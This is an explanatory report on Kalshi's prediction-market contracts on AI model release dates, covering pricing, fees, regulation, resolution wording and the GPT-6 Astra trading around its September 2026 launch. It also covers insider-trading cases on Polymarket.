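# Kalshi contracts on AI model release dates

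## Kalshi and its contracts on AI model releases

Kalshi is a US exchange on which people trade contracts about future events, such as next month's inflation figure, the winner of an election or tomorrow's high temperature in a given city. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, licensed it in November 2020 as a designated contract market, the legal category for a regulated futures exchange, and it opened in 2021. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes it as the country's first federally licensed prediction market. Since April 2023, Kalshi has also certified contracts on when AI companies will release particular models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5 and later including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The prices of these contracts also serve as a public forecast of launch dates, though how reliable that forecast is depends a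 good deal on how the trading works.

### What a contract pays and what its price means

Traders in an event contract buy Yes if they expect a stated event to happen and No if they doubt it. The contract pays $1 to the side that is right and nothing to the other. The two buyers together put up that dollar. Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?* gives the example of a Yes at 60 cents and a No at 40.

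A price therefore works as a rough probability. If Yes costs 40 cents, a trader who puts the chance of the event at 50% has a reason to buy, because they expect to get back 50 cents on average for each 40 spent. A trader who puts the chance at 30% has a reason to buy No instead, paying 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average. Only a trader who puts it at exactly 40% expects to gain nothing from either. Buying Yes pushes its price up and selling pushes it down, until the two roughly balance. The brokerage Fidelity explains a 40-cent price to its customers in the same way. Kalshi's *How to read probabilities* also gives the betting odds. A Yes at 25 cents risks 25 cents to win 75, or three to one.

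Reading a contract's price as a probability is a convention, and economists have argued over how closely prices follow traders' beliefs. Bürgi and colleagues recount Charles Manski's 2006 result that if traders stake everything they have on their preferred side, a price of *p* is compatible with an average belief anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². For a 40-cent contract, that range is 16% to 64%. Other economists showed that price and average belief coincide if traders size their bets to maximize the logarithm of their wealth and their beliefs spread evenly around the middle.

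Kalshi's prices have been fairly accurate, except on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues compared prices with outcomes for 46,282 contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. Events happened roughly as often as their prices implied, and accuracy improved as closing time approached. But buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit, so long shots on Kalshi are usually less likely than their prices suggest. The data cover only the last ten days before each market closed, whereas contracts on AI models stay open for months. Evidence on longer periods comes from an older exchange, InTrade, where prices well ahead of closing were too high for long shots and too low for favorites. One explanation is that traders will not pay full value for a dollar that arrives much later. Kalshi reduces this effect by paying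 interest on customers' balances, including money tied up in open positions.

Traders, not Kalshi, set the prices. A "maker" posts an offer and waits, while a "taker" accepts an offer that someone else has posted. The bid is the highest price a buyer currently offers, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will currently accept. The large percentage on Kalshi's website is the price of the last trade, however long ago that was, so it can differ from both. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a contract on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3%. On May 7, 2025, the site showed 28%, but buying Yes cost 32 cents. Only $33.60 worth was on sale at that price, so a buyer with $34 could have moved the ask to 33 cents. The market's estimate was somewhere between 28% and 32%.

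Kalshi earns its money from a fee on each trade. For a taker the general formula is

fee = 0.07 × contracts × price × (1 − price),

with the price in dollars. A purchase of 100 Yes contracts at 40 cents costs $40, and the fee is 0.07 × 100 × 0.40 × 0.60 = $1.68. The buyer therefore breaks even only if the true chance is about 41.7%. Kalshi already had this formula in the fee schedule it filed with the CFTC in 2022, and InGame (2026), a news site on prediction markets, confirmed it on September 1, with makers paying a quarter of the taker's rate. In Kalshi's *Fees*, a help page, the company says that maker fees apply only in some markets and that certain events carry fees of their own.

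The fee per contract is highest at a price of 50 cents and shrinks toward either end of the price range. As a share of the money spent, however, it falls as the price rises. Allium's *Kalshi Fees* puts it at 6.3% for 10-cent contracts and 0.7% for 90-cent ones. Rounding adds a little to the fee on small orders. According to Kalshi's *Fee Rounding*, the exchange keeps the balances of customers who are not direct members to the whole cent, and refunds excess rounding when one order fills in several pieces.

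### Self-certification and the series since 2023

Kalshi does not need permission to list a new contract. Under the CFTC's Regulation 40.2, it self-certifies the contract by sending the Commission the terms and a written declaration that the contract complies with the law. According to a court brief of January 23, 2026, reproduced in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026), the exchange can then start trading at once, without any action by the CFTC. A status of "certified" in the Commission's records thus means that Kalshi vouched for the contract, not that anyone at the agency examined the wording and approved it.

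The Commission can still prohibit a contract after an exchange has certified it. In an order of September 22, the CFTC (2023) prohibited contracts that Kalshi had certified on which party would control each chamber of Congress, because it found that they involved gaming and activity unlawful under state law and were contrary to the public interest. Dentons' *Kalshi v. CFTC* (2024) reports that a federal district court later sided with Kalshi. The power to prohibit covers contracts that involve activities listed in the statute, such as gaming and war, and launching a language model does not obviously fall under any of them. On December 4, 2026, the Commission approved a final rule on how it makes such determinations, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

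The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023) lists the first contract in the AI series as "Will GPT-5 be released by date?", certified on April 11, 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the month before. The agency's record classifies the contract as a swap and, more specifically, as a binary option, which has only two possible payouts. Trading may have begun after the certification date, since the date on an exchange's filing is often earlier than the day trading begins, as InGame has observed of a later Kalshi product.

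Nine months later, on January 22, Kalshi filed *Will GPT-4.5 be released by &lt;date&gt;?* (2024), which sets out the contract's whole design in a few pages. Prices move in one-cent steps between 1 and 99 cents. Trading runs around the clock except during maintenance. OpenAI is the source agency, meaning that its statements serve as evidence of the outcome. No member may stand to lose more than $25,000, which at 40 cents a contract allows a position of 62,500 contracts. Kalshi justified the product publicly in a couple of sentences about the acceleration of AI progress and put its analysis of the risks the contract would help hedge in a confidential appendix.

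Both of these filings concerned one named model. Kalshi later wrote a general template, *MODELRELEASE*, with blanks for the organization, model and date. The exchange can fill these in as it likes, so the same terms can cover a Gemini version from Google or a Grok version from xAI. The template is undated, but it replaces the $25,000 "position limit" of 2024 with a "position accountability level" of the same size for each deadline. This level is a threshold at which an exchange may start asking a trader questions, not a hard cap. Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) notified the CFTC of rule changes effective November 27 of that year, so the template is probably later than that, though this evidence is not conclusive.

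The regulator has since objected to forms of this kind. On July 24, 2026, the CFTC's market oversight staff advised exchanges not to submit broad, template-style certifications that combine many possible contracts, because the staff cannot then judge whether the exchange has properly examined each one (Markets Media, *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series*, 2026). An exchange may still certify a group of contracts as a class if each one refers back to a specific contract already certified or approved, and all use identical sources and methods for determining the payout, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). A ladder of dates for one OpenAI model could plausibly meet that test. A form in which the source agency is whichever company fills the blank looks much harder to fit, since the staff said they worry that each source brings its own risk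 of manipulation. Neither account of the advisory mentions AI contracts, so this is an inference from the wording. The staff also warned that if they find a certification inadequate, they may recommend a stay of listing or require the exchange to withdraw the contracts and resubmit them one by one.

### Ladders, and the Grok 5 prices of May 2026

The blank for the date lets Kalshi list several yes/no contracts for a single model, with successive deadlines. This report calls the set a ladder and each contract a rung. Each rung trades separately.

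Contracts with different deadlines for the same model overlap. If the model comes out in June, the contracts for release before July, before October and before the end of the year all pay. The price of Yes should therefore rise, or at least stay level, as the deadline gets later. The chance of a release between two deadlines is the later price minus the earlier one. Adding the prices together is a mistake, because it counts an early release once for every deadline it meets. People used to contracts on who will win an election can easily make this mistake, because only one candidate can win and those prices should add up to about a dollar.

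On May 9, 2026 Kalshi's ladder on Grok 5, the next major model from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood as follows.

| Deadline | Price of Yes on Kalshi | Implied chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | about 15¢ | 15% |
| Before October 2026 | about 88¢ | 88 − 15 = 73% |
| Before 2027 | about 86¢ | 86 − 88 = −2% |

The first two rows make sense. Traders apparently thought a launch by the end of June unlikely and a launch in the third quarter very likely. If one spreads the 73 points evenly over July, August and September, the even-odds date falls in the middle of August. (The sum of the three prices is 189, which is not the probability of anything.)

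The prices in the third row cannot both be correct probabilities, because a release before October is also a release before 2027, so the second event cannot be less likely than the first. Only a few dollars had traded, so the latest price on each rung may reflect one person's small order, and the two orders may have been placed hours or days apart. For example, with invented numbers, if the October rung had a bid of 85 cents and an ask of 88, and the 2027 rung had a bid of 86 and an ask of 90, the last trades could be at 88 and 86 even if every trader thought the later deadline more likely to be met. InGame puts the usual gap between bid and ask in thin markets at 5 to 10 cents or more, several times the difference between the two prices in the third row.

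If the two prices really contradicted each other, a trader who could deal at both would have a guaranteed profit. Yes on "before 2027" costs 86 cents and No on "before October" costs 12, for a total of 98 cents. If Grok 5 comes out before October, the Yes pays a dollar. If it does not come out before 2027, the No pays a dollar. If it comes out in between, both pay. The trader therefore receives at least a dollar for 98 cents.

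Fees would cut the guaranteed profit on 100 such pairs from $2.00 to 41 cents, on an outlay of almost $100. After rounding up, the formula gives fees of 85 cents for the Yes contracts and 74 cents for the No contracts. The money might be locked up until the end of the year. If either the bid or the ask were one cent less favorable than quoted, the trade would no longer guarantee a profit. Traders therefore have little reason to correct a ladder that is out of order by a cent or two, and such errors can last a long time. A sensible reading of the Grok 5 prices is that Kalshi's traders put the chance of a release by either of the later deadlines between 80 and 90 percent, and that the prices contained no usable information about the last three months of the year.

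### How Polymarket differs

Much of the public evidence on trading in AI releases comes from Kalshi's rival Polymarket, whose trades settle on a public blockchain. Anyone can follow what a given Polymarket wallet buys without knowing who owns it, whereas Kalshi keeps its records on its own systems. Kalshi also decides outcomes itself, while Polymarket relies on an outside "oracle" called UMA. Anyone may propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and others then have two hours to challenge it. After a second challenge, the holders of UMA's token vote. A rule that applies from January 29, 2027 will require exchanges under the CFTC to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

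## What counts as a release and as the named model

A contract on a model's release date must also define what kind of access makes a model public and which models count as the one in the title. Kalshi has defined both in different ways since 2023, so two contracts with nearly identical titles can pay out on different events. A trader who reads only the title can therefore predict the launch correctly and still lose money.

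### From "announced the creation" to "released to the public"

Kalshi's first contract in the series had "released" in its title but apparently did not require a release. OpenAI only had to have "announced the creation" of a model named GPT-5 for the contract to resolve Yes. *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold, quotes that wording from Kalshi's terms for 2024, and the 2023 filing probably had the same criterion. OpenAI could have triggered a Yes by announcing that GPT-5 existed, months before anyone outside the company could use it. A model under any other name did not count, even if people called it the spiritual successor of GPT-4.

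Polymarket had a contract that paid if OpenAI did not announce GPT-5 in 2024. A trader who bought Yes on both this and the Kalshi contract could have lost both stakes, even though the two looked like opposites and the pair seemed certain to pay a dollar. Polymarket's definition of GPT-5 also included any successor to GPT-4 that was a comparable improvement to GPT-4 over GPT-3. If OpenAI had announced such a model under a new name, the Kalshi contract would have resolved No because the name was wrong, and the Polymarket contract would have resolved No because the model met its definition of GPT-5.

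In January 2024 Kalshi became more flexible about the model's name but stricter about what counted as a release. Under the GPT-4.5 terms in Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), OpenAI had to release the model, but a beta or test version was enough, even if only paying users had access. The model had to be called GPT-4.5 or be a successor to GPT-4 in the way that GPT-3.5 was to GPT-3. If OpenAI went straight to GPT-5, the contract resolved No. The terms did not distinguish between open and closed betas. Polymarket's GPT-4.5 contract for March 31, 2024, which the data site Struct reproduces, used the same comparison with GPT-3.5 and accepted betas unless they were closed. A test with a few invited customers might therefore have paid out on Kalshi but not on Polymarket.

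Kalshi's later MODELRELEASE template brought the two platforms' rules closer together. The company must now release the model "to the public", so a closed beta no longer counts, though a release to only some paid members still does. The template also changes the time window. The GPT-4.5 contract paid on a release "by" its date, so a launch on the last day counted. MODELRELEASE requires a launch after Kalshi issues the contract and "before" the date, so a contract with an October 1 deadline requires a launch by September 30.

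Kalshi's *GENRELEASE*, a general template for product releases from video games to government reports, is much stricter. For software, it rules out beta releases, developer previews, limited access programs and access for developers or industry only. It also ranks its sources, from the releasing company down through app stores to news outlets such as Reuters and TechCrunch. It probably does not govern the AI contracts, since the Grok 5 rules reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026) follow MODELRELEASE instead. Those rules require a public release outside a closed beta but let xAI limit it to a high-cost subscription tier.

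### Testing the wording on real launches

AI companies rarely open a model to everyone at once. The table below applies the three Kalshi texts to five common forms of access, along with the terms of Polymarket's GPT-6 contract as shown on the site Orrery. "Probably" marks an interpretation of the wording, not a ruling by either exchange.

| Form of access | Kalshi, GPT-4.5 (2024) | Kalshi, MODELRELEASE | Kalshi, GENRELEASE | Polymarket, GPT-6 |
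|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed beta | Probably counts | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Waitlist anyone can join | Probably counts once some users have access | Unclear | Probably does not count | Counts |
| Costly subscription tier only | Counts | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Preview open to all paying users | Counts | Probably counts | Does not count | Probably counts, as an open beta |
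| Business customers first | Probably counts | Unclear | Probably does not count | Unclear |

The platforms differ most clearly on waitlists. Polymarket explicitly accepts "open rolling waitlist signups", while Kalshi's MODELRELEASE does not mention waitlists. A Kalshi trader would have to argue either that the first people admitted are members of the public or that a company that picks its users is still running a closed beta.

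Counting a preview as the release can move a model's release date by weeks. In *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, an article on the betting-analysis site Stokastic, Hari (2026) dates OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 to June 26, 2026 and its general availability to July 9. A contract with a July 1 deadline would have resolved to No under GENRELEASE. Under MODELRELEASE, the outcome would have depended on who could use the preview, because that template doesn't count closed betas but has no rule on previews.

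The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 raised another question about the meaning of "to the public". OpenAI began a phased rollout on September 3 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), starting with enterprise users (Compton, 2026, *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). Readers could not use it yet, according to the headline of Schoon (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it over the following week (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). By September 4, it was reaching Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans, according to an update in Hall (2026), *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

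September 4 clearly satisfies MODELRELEASE, because people on a $100 plan are "some paid members". September 3 is less clear, because enterprise customers also pay, but an individual could not simply sign up and use the model, as most people would expect of a public release. The one-day difference mattered little to Kalshi's traders, since the nearest deadlines on its two ladders were September 16 and 18. But it could decide the outcome of a Polymarket contract on whether Astra would be released by September 3.

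### GPT-4o and the successor clause

When OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, Kalshi had a contract open on whether GPT-4.5 would come out by June 30. Kalshi (2024) decided that GPT-4o met the contract's successor clause despite its different name. It reasoned that the clause was meant for a model that was more than an update such as GPT-4 Turbo but short of GPT-5, and not confined to a niche use. GPT-3.5 had started a new subclass of models, and OpenAI's documentation presented GPT-4o in the same way, as its new flagship. Kalshi also cited GPT-4o's separate training dataset, its multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text) and OpenAI's statement that it produced text twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Kalshi counted the release even though some features were still missing that day.

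This reasoning implies a Yes, and it is a defensible reading of the full terms. Traders who had relied on the website had more reason to complain, because the rules summary in Kalshi's *GPT-4.5 released in Q2 2024?* stated that the market would resolve to Yes if GPT-4.5 had been released to the public, and omitted the successor clause. The ruling does not seem to have caused a public dispute, perhaps because trading in the market totaled only $19,128.

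Others continued to treat GPT-4.5 as unreleased. Polymarket had a contract on its release by February 28, 2025. According to Struct's copy of the definition, the contract also accepted a successor to GPT-4 if the step was comparable to that from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. Kalshi had used almost the same comparison, but the two exchanges reached different answers. If GPT-4o had been that successor, Polymarket's contract would have made little sense nine months later. In December 2024, Kalshi itself certified a contract on whether OpenAI would release "a model called GPT4.5 before one called GPT5", according to the CFTC's records.

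### What's in a name

The word "called" in that December title makes the outcome much easier to check. Kalshi used the name again in March 2025, when it certified a contract that the CFTC lists as being on "a model named GPT6". Kalshi may have learned from GPT-4o, although it had also relied on the name alone for GPT-5.

A bare name has a weakness too, because companies skip numbers. The Grok 5 contract pays if xAI releases Grok 5. If xAI went straight to Grok 6, the contract would resolve to No under a literal reading, even though traders who bought Yes had correctly foreseen a major new model. By 2026 Kalshi's GPT-6 rules covered this case with the words "a model called GPT-6 or greater", which Hari quotes. This wording works well for a single series of numbers. It is less clear in a form such as "Gemini 3.5 Pro or greater", because Google's names combine a version number with a tier. A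 later model in Flash, the lighter and cheaper tier, would have a higher version number but belong to a lower tier.

For OpenAI's next model, Kalshi ran a second ladder that did not depend on the model's number. OpenAI had disclosed a model named Astra on August 1, 2026, in a post about its results on ten open problems in mathematics, and reportedly had not decided whether to sell it as GPT-6. As Hari describes the rules, the Astra contract paid on a public release of any model named Astra, in any variant, and listed "GPT-6 Astra" as one such name. It also paid on a release under any other commercial name if OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting confirmed that the release shared the underlying model disclosed on August 1. Assuming a public release before the deadline, the two contracts would have paid as follows.

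| What OpenAI releases | GPT-6 contract | Astra contract |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-6 Astra" (the name it chose) | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-6", confirmed as the August model | Yes | Yes |
| "Astra", with no number | No | Yes |
| "GPT-5.7", confirmed as the August model | No | Yes |
| "GPT-6" or "GPT-7", a different model | Yes | No |
| "GPT-5.7", a different model | No | No |

Except in the fifth row, every release that triggers a payout on the GPT-6 contract also triggers one on the Astra contract. If traders consider that row negligible, dividing the GPT-6 price by the Astra price for the same deadline gives the chance that the model will have the number 6 in its name, given that it comes out in time. On September 2, the day before the launch, Hari used Kalshi's October prices to calculate a chance of about 89%. Kalshi's nearest deadlines couldn't be used because they didn't match. They were "before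 September 16" for GPT-6 and "before September 18" for Astra, so a GPT-6 Astra released on September 16 or 17 would have triggered a payout only on the Astra contract.

Unlike Kalshi's, Polymarket's GPT-6 contract accepted a product explicitly named GPT-6 or one "recognized as a successor to GPT-5", provided that the improvement was comparable to the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Labels such as GPT-5.5 did not count. Struct shows that Polymarket's 2025 contract on GPT-5 had the same clause, shifted back one generation. A model sold only as "Astra" would not have counted for Kalshi's GPT-6 ladder, but could have counted on Polymarket if people saw it as a large enough improvement. The clause protects traders against a change of branding, but a press release cannot settle whether an improvement is large enough. In a dispute, the holders of UMA's token would have had to decide. Polymarket's contract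 on Astra itself used a test much like Kalshi's. According to Polymarket (2026), a model labeled GPT-5.7 or GPT-6 counted only if OpenAI or credible reporting confirmed that it was Astra.

MODELRELEASE also has no rule on whether a cheaper "mini" version counts as the named model. The Astra rules covered variants, but under the GPT-6 rules a trader could argue either way about a "GPT-6 mini". Polymarket's rules are explicit but inconsistent. According to Struct, its GPT-5.5 contract counted Mini and Nano versions and even later point releases such as GPT-5.6. After the September launch, Polymarket listed a contract on an Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher that excluded task-specific models, models with tier names such as Sol, and every new mode or snapshot of GPT-6 Astra.

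### Who decides, and when

Kalshi decides the outcome from what the source agency has published. Under MODELRELEASE, the firm that controls the launch therefore also supplies the evidence for it. The Astra rules were broader because Kalshi could also use credible reporting to establish that two names belonged to one model.

Two other sites that display Kalshi's Grok contracts list OpenAI as the source, although OpenAI competes with xAI and does not announce its launches. The crypto wallet Solflare shows "Outcome verified from OpenAI" on its page *When will xAI release Grok 4.2?*, and ClearMarket's data record for Grok 5 links to OpenAI's website in its source field. Most likely, someone copied the field from an older OpenAI contract. Under MODELRELEASE, the source agency would be xAI. The error matters a little because Kalshi bars employees of the source agency from trading, and read literally,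 that rule would bar OpenAI's staff instead of xAI's. ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of contract rules, gave the Grok 5 contract a C, in part because it found no rule for conflicts between sources.

Kalshi can correct such a mistake. The GPT-4.5 filing allowed it to change the source agency by filing a formal amendment with the CFTC. In a 2022 filing for another contract, Kalshi described a quicker route under Rule 7.2 of its rulebook, which let it name a new source after trading had begun if something had materially affected the old one's reliability or transparency.

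Kalshi decides each contract's result as of its expiration time, 10:00 a.m. Eastern. MODELRELEASE sets the latest expiration on the deadline date and lets trading run until then, so a contract on a release before October 1 can trade for about ten hours after the launch window closes. If the company launches earlier, Kalshi can bring expiration forward. It added this power to Rule 7.2 in 2024, along with the power to delay expiration until data become available. The GPT-4o market followed the usual timing. OpenAI released the model on a Monday, the market closed shortly after 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and the payout was due an hour later. The template excludes later revisions to the evidence, so withdrawing or renaming a model after expiration would not change the result.

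Before it pays out, Kalshi may open an outcome review at its sole discretion. If it cannot determine the outcome at expiration, MODELRELEASE lets it set the payouts under Rule 6.3(b), and it need not pay one side a dollar and the other nothing. In February 2026, Kalshi could not decide whether Cardi B's appearance in the Super Bowl halftime show counted as a "performance", because she danced but may not have sung. It settled at the last price before trading paused, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, as Fortune (2026) reported, while Polymarket resolved its own contract to Yes and faced a challenge. Kalshi could settle a contract on an AI launch the same way. For example, a company might open a model to enterprise customers on the last evening before a deadline, and Kalshi might find the case ambiguous. If it then settled at a last price of 60 cents for Yes, a buyer who had paid 90 cents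 would get back 60.

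## How announcements, leaks and inside information move prices

A release-date contract usually depends on both when a model launches and what it is called. Kalshi's two OpenAI ladders in the summer of 2026 separated these questions. News about timing should move both ladders, but news about the name should move only the GPT-6 ladder, because the Astra contracts paid out regardless of the model's name. On September 2, the day before the launch, the GPT-6 prices fell and then rose by more than 60 cents, while the Astra prices barely moved.

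### The news before the launch

On July 31, The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had shown the model to two senators in Washington. The report called Astra a tentative name and said that OpenAI had not decided whether to sell the model as GPT-6 or another GPT-5 version, such as GPT-5.7. Hari, who recorded the prices on both ladders, found no later reporting on the name before the launch. OpenAI referred to the model only as "Astra".

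Several of OpenAI's August posts were relevant to the release timing. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the top level in its safety framework. On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in some training, including part of Astra's, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted the largest paused run on August 28 and mentioned "our upcoming model, Astra" the same day. A day later, TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased AI features, reported wider internal testing, and accounts on X shared unsourced rumors of a launch in the first week of September. On August 30, Kalshi's contract on a GPT-6 release before October 1 was priced at about 46 cents.

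OpenAI then confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Hari quotes the sentence that mattered most to traders: "We plan to make Astra available soon." The post gave no date or version number. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI said it had since added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity and stronger safeguards against misuse. Traders could reasonably conclude that the main obstacle to a launch was gone.

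### The reversal of September 2

The table gives Kalshi prices from Hari's account, in Eastern time.

| Time | GPT-6 before October 1 | Astra before September 18 |
|---|---|---|
| August 31, night | – | 73¢ bid |
| September 1, evening | 49¢ bid | 82¢ |
| September 2, 4 a.m. | 61¢ | – |
| September 2, 11 a.m. | 19¢ bid, with trades as low as 17¢ | 93¢ or more |
| September 2, 12:27 p.m. | 83–85¢ | – |
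| September 2, 3:05 p.m. | 87¢ bid, 89¢ ask | 97¢ bid, 98¢ ask |

The announcement can account for the rise to 61 cents. On Tuesday evening, the GPT-6 price was at most 60% of the Astra price for the same deadline, since Astra before October should have cost at least as much as Astra before September 18, which was at 82 cents. If traders kept their view of the model's name and became nearly certain of a September launch, GPT-6 before October should have risen to just under 60 cents, which is close to the price it reached.

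The later price moves must have had another cause. By 11 a.m. on Wednesday, traders put the chance that the model would be called GPT-6 at about 20% or less (19 divided by 93 is 0.20). The September 16 contract, which Kalshi had listed only the evening before, traded as low as 6 cents. Then GPT-6 contracts for every date jumped in the minutes before 12:30. Hari found no OpenAI statement that day that could explain the jump.

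By mid-afternoon the midpoints of the October prices were 88 cents for GPT-6 and 98.5 cents for Astra. Their ratio, 88 / 98.5 ≈ 0.89, is Hari's 89% chance that the name would be GPT-6. Polymarket's prices for September 15 gave a similar ratio, 87.5 / 97.7 ≈ 0.90. This is only weak confirmation, because traders can watch both platforms and copy prices from one to the other.

The division is valid only if no other model is sold as GPT-6, both ladders use the same test of public access, and their prices are reliable probabilities. Calculated from bids and asks instead of midpoints, the ratio could be anywhere from 88% to 91%.

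Hari gave six AI models the same question, the contract rules and the dated news, but no prices. Their median estimate for the name was 39%, and the estimates ranged from 33% to 44%. Their answers cited the July report that the name was undecided, OpenAI's consistent use of "Astra" and its recent habit of point releases such as GPT-5.5. Their estimates were much closer to Kalshi's on timing, with a median of 83.5% for Astra before October.

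OpenAI called the model GPT-6 Astra, so the afternoon traders were much closer to the truth than the panel. At 11 a.m., though, the panel's forecast was more accurate than Kalshi's price. One launch is not enough to show which method is better, but it counts against Hari's advice to treat a 60-point move with no statement behind it as evidence of how convinced traders are, not of the facts. A reader who followed that advice would have discounted a price that turned out to be right.

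### The launch and the payout

"Today, we are releasing GPT‑6 Astra," OpenAI wrote on September 3 in its *Safety overview* (2026). But the launch wording quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) described the model as "rolling out today to a limited set of organizations". These organizations were members of a program called Daybreak Access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

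The GPT-6 contracts for July 1, August 1 and September 1 had already settled to No. Four other GPT-6 contracts and five Astra contracts were still open. All nine should have resolved to Yes, because Pro subscribers had access by September 4, well before the earliest remaining deadline. Hari wrote before the launch, so the payout time has to be inferred from the rules. On the timetable it used for GPT-4o, Kalshi would have closed the contracts on the morning of September 4 if it counted the first day's access, or on September 5 if it waited for subscribers.

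The phased access therefore probably did not affect who won on Kalshi. On Polymarket, the contract on a release by September 3 had traded at 85.5% the previous afternoon. Its buyers could have faced a dispute, because a program limited to selected organizations looks a lot like a closed beta.

### A leak, informed trading or imitation

The 85.5% on Polymarket is a clue to what happened at lunchtime on September 2. OpenAI had said only "soon", yet traders were nearly certain of a launch the next day. Talk on X about the first week of September might explain some of that confidence, but that talk was quite specific for a rumor. By then, OpenAI's staff and probably some of the organizations due to get access knew the date and the name.

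The GPT-6 price may have jumped because the name leaked to many traders at once through a post, a screenshot or a private chat. It may also have jumped because a few people who knew the name bought contracts before anyone else learned it. The speed of the jump fits a leak somewhat better, because someone with private knowledge would normally buy slowly to get as many contracts as possible at 20 cents. In a thin market, though, a single large order can also move the price a long way.

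Traders may also have followed one another. In the hour after noon, 22,795 contracts changed hands on the October rung, while open interest fell from about 86,000 to about 80,000. Open interest falls only when a holder of Yes and a holder of No both exit in the same trade. At least 6,000 of the contracts must therefore have come from such exits, presumably by people who had bet on another name that morning and gave up as the price rose. Their buying would have pushed the price up further, but it doesn't explain what started the rise.

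The outcome is weak evidence that somebody knew the name, rather than that traders were only copying one another. Traders would have had perhaps an even chance of ending up with the right name by copying, but would almost certainly have done so if somebody knew it. That favors a leak or informed trading by only about two to one. Neither explanation accounts for the morning, when traders wrongly sold GPT-6 down to 17 cents. Hari accuses nobody of insider trading and describes the day as one wave of traders overwhelming another.

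The possible profit was small. Even if buyers had paid only 20 cents for every contract traded on the October rung in that hour, they would have made about $18,000 in total before fees.

### Suspected insiders on Polymarket

Early in 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Wired reported the dismissal, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* excerpts that report. OpenAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor their trades, so it is unclear whether the case involved a model's release date.

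Wired reported an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of Polymarket bets on OpenAI since March 2023. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected inside trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. Some of the bets concerned the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's browser. In the 40 hours before the browser launched, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

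The browser case suggests insider trading, but the flagged wallets are not proven to belong to insiders. The analysis does not show how many new wallets placed large bets and lost, so it is unclear how unusual 13 winners are. One person can also open several wallets. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning from David Szakonyi of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit that studied suspicious bets on military events, that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets on Polymarket. Perhaps only the earliest of the 13 similar bets reflected private knowledge.

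In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information found. The bets would be more suspicious if the accounts paid 10 cents a contract, which would have required luck or inside information, than if they paid 80 cents, when most traders would have agreed with them.

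In November 2025, a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon won more than $150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0, according to Gizmodo. The odds were much less lopsided than in the account's later bets, Gizmodo adds. In December, the account won 22 of 23 bets on Google's annual list of popular searches, and an X user publicly called its owner a Google insider. InGame noted that Polymarket's rules did not address such trading at the time.

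On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against a Google software engineer they identified as the account's owner (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). They allege that he risked about $2.75 million on markets related to Google's internal information between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million. These are allegations, not court findings. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

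The charges cover a period that includes the Gemini launch, but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention Gemini. The CFTC's parallel civil complaint concerns the search list, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026). Google told Fortune (2026) that the employee had found the material with a tool available to all employees. A launch date may be just as easy to find, because engineers, marketers and customer support all have to prepare for it.

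### Kalshi's bans and its first cases

Kalshi's Rule 5.13(s) bars people from trading a contract if they are employees of its source agency, have material non-public information about it, or can influence its outcome. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* lists OpenAI as the source agency for the GPT-5 contract.

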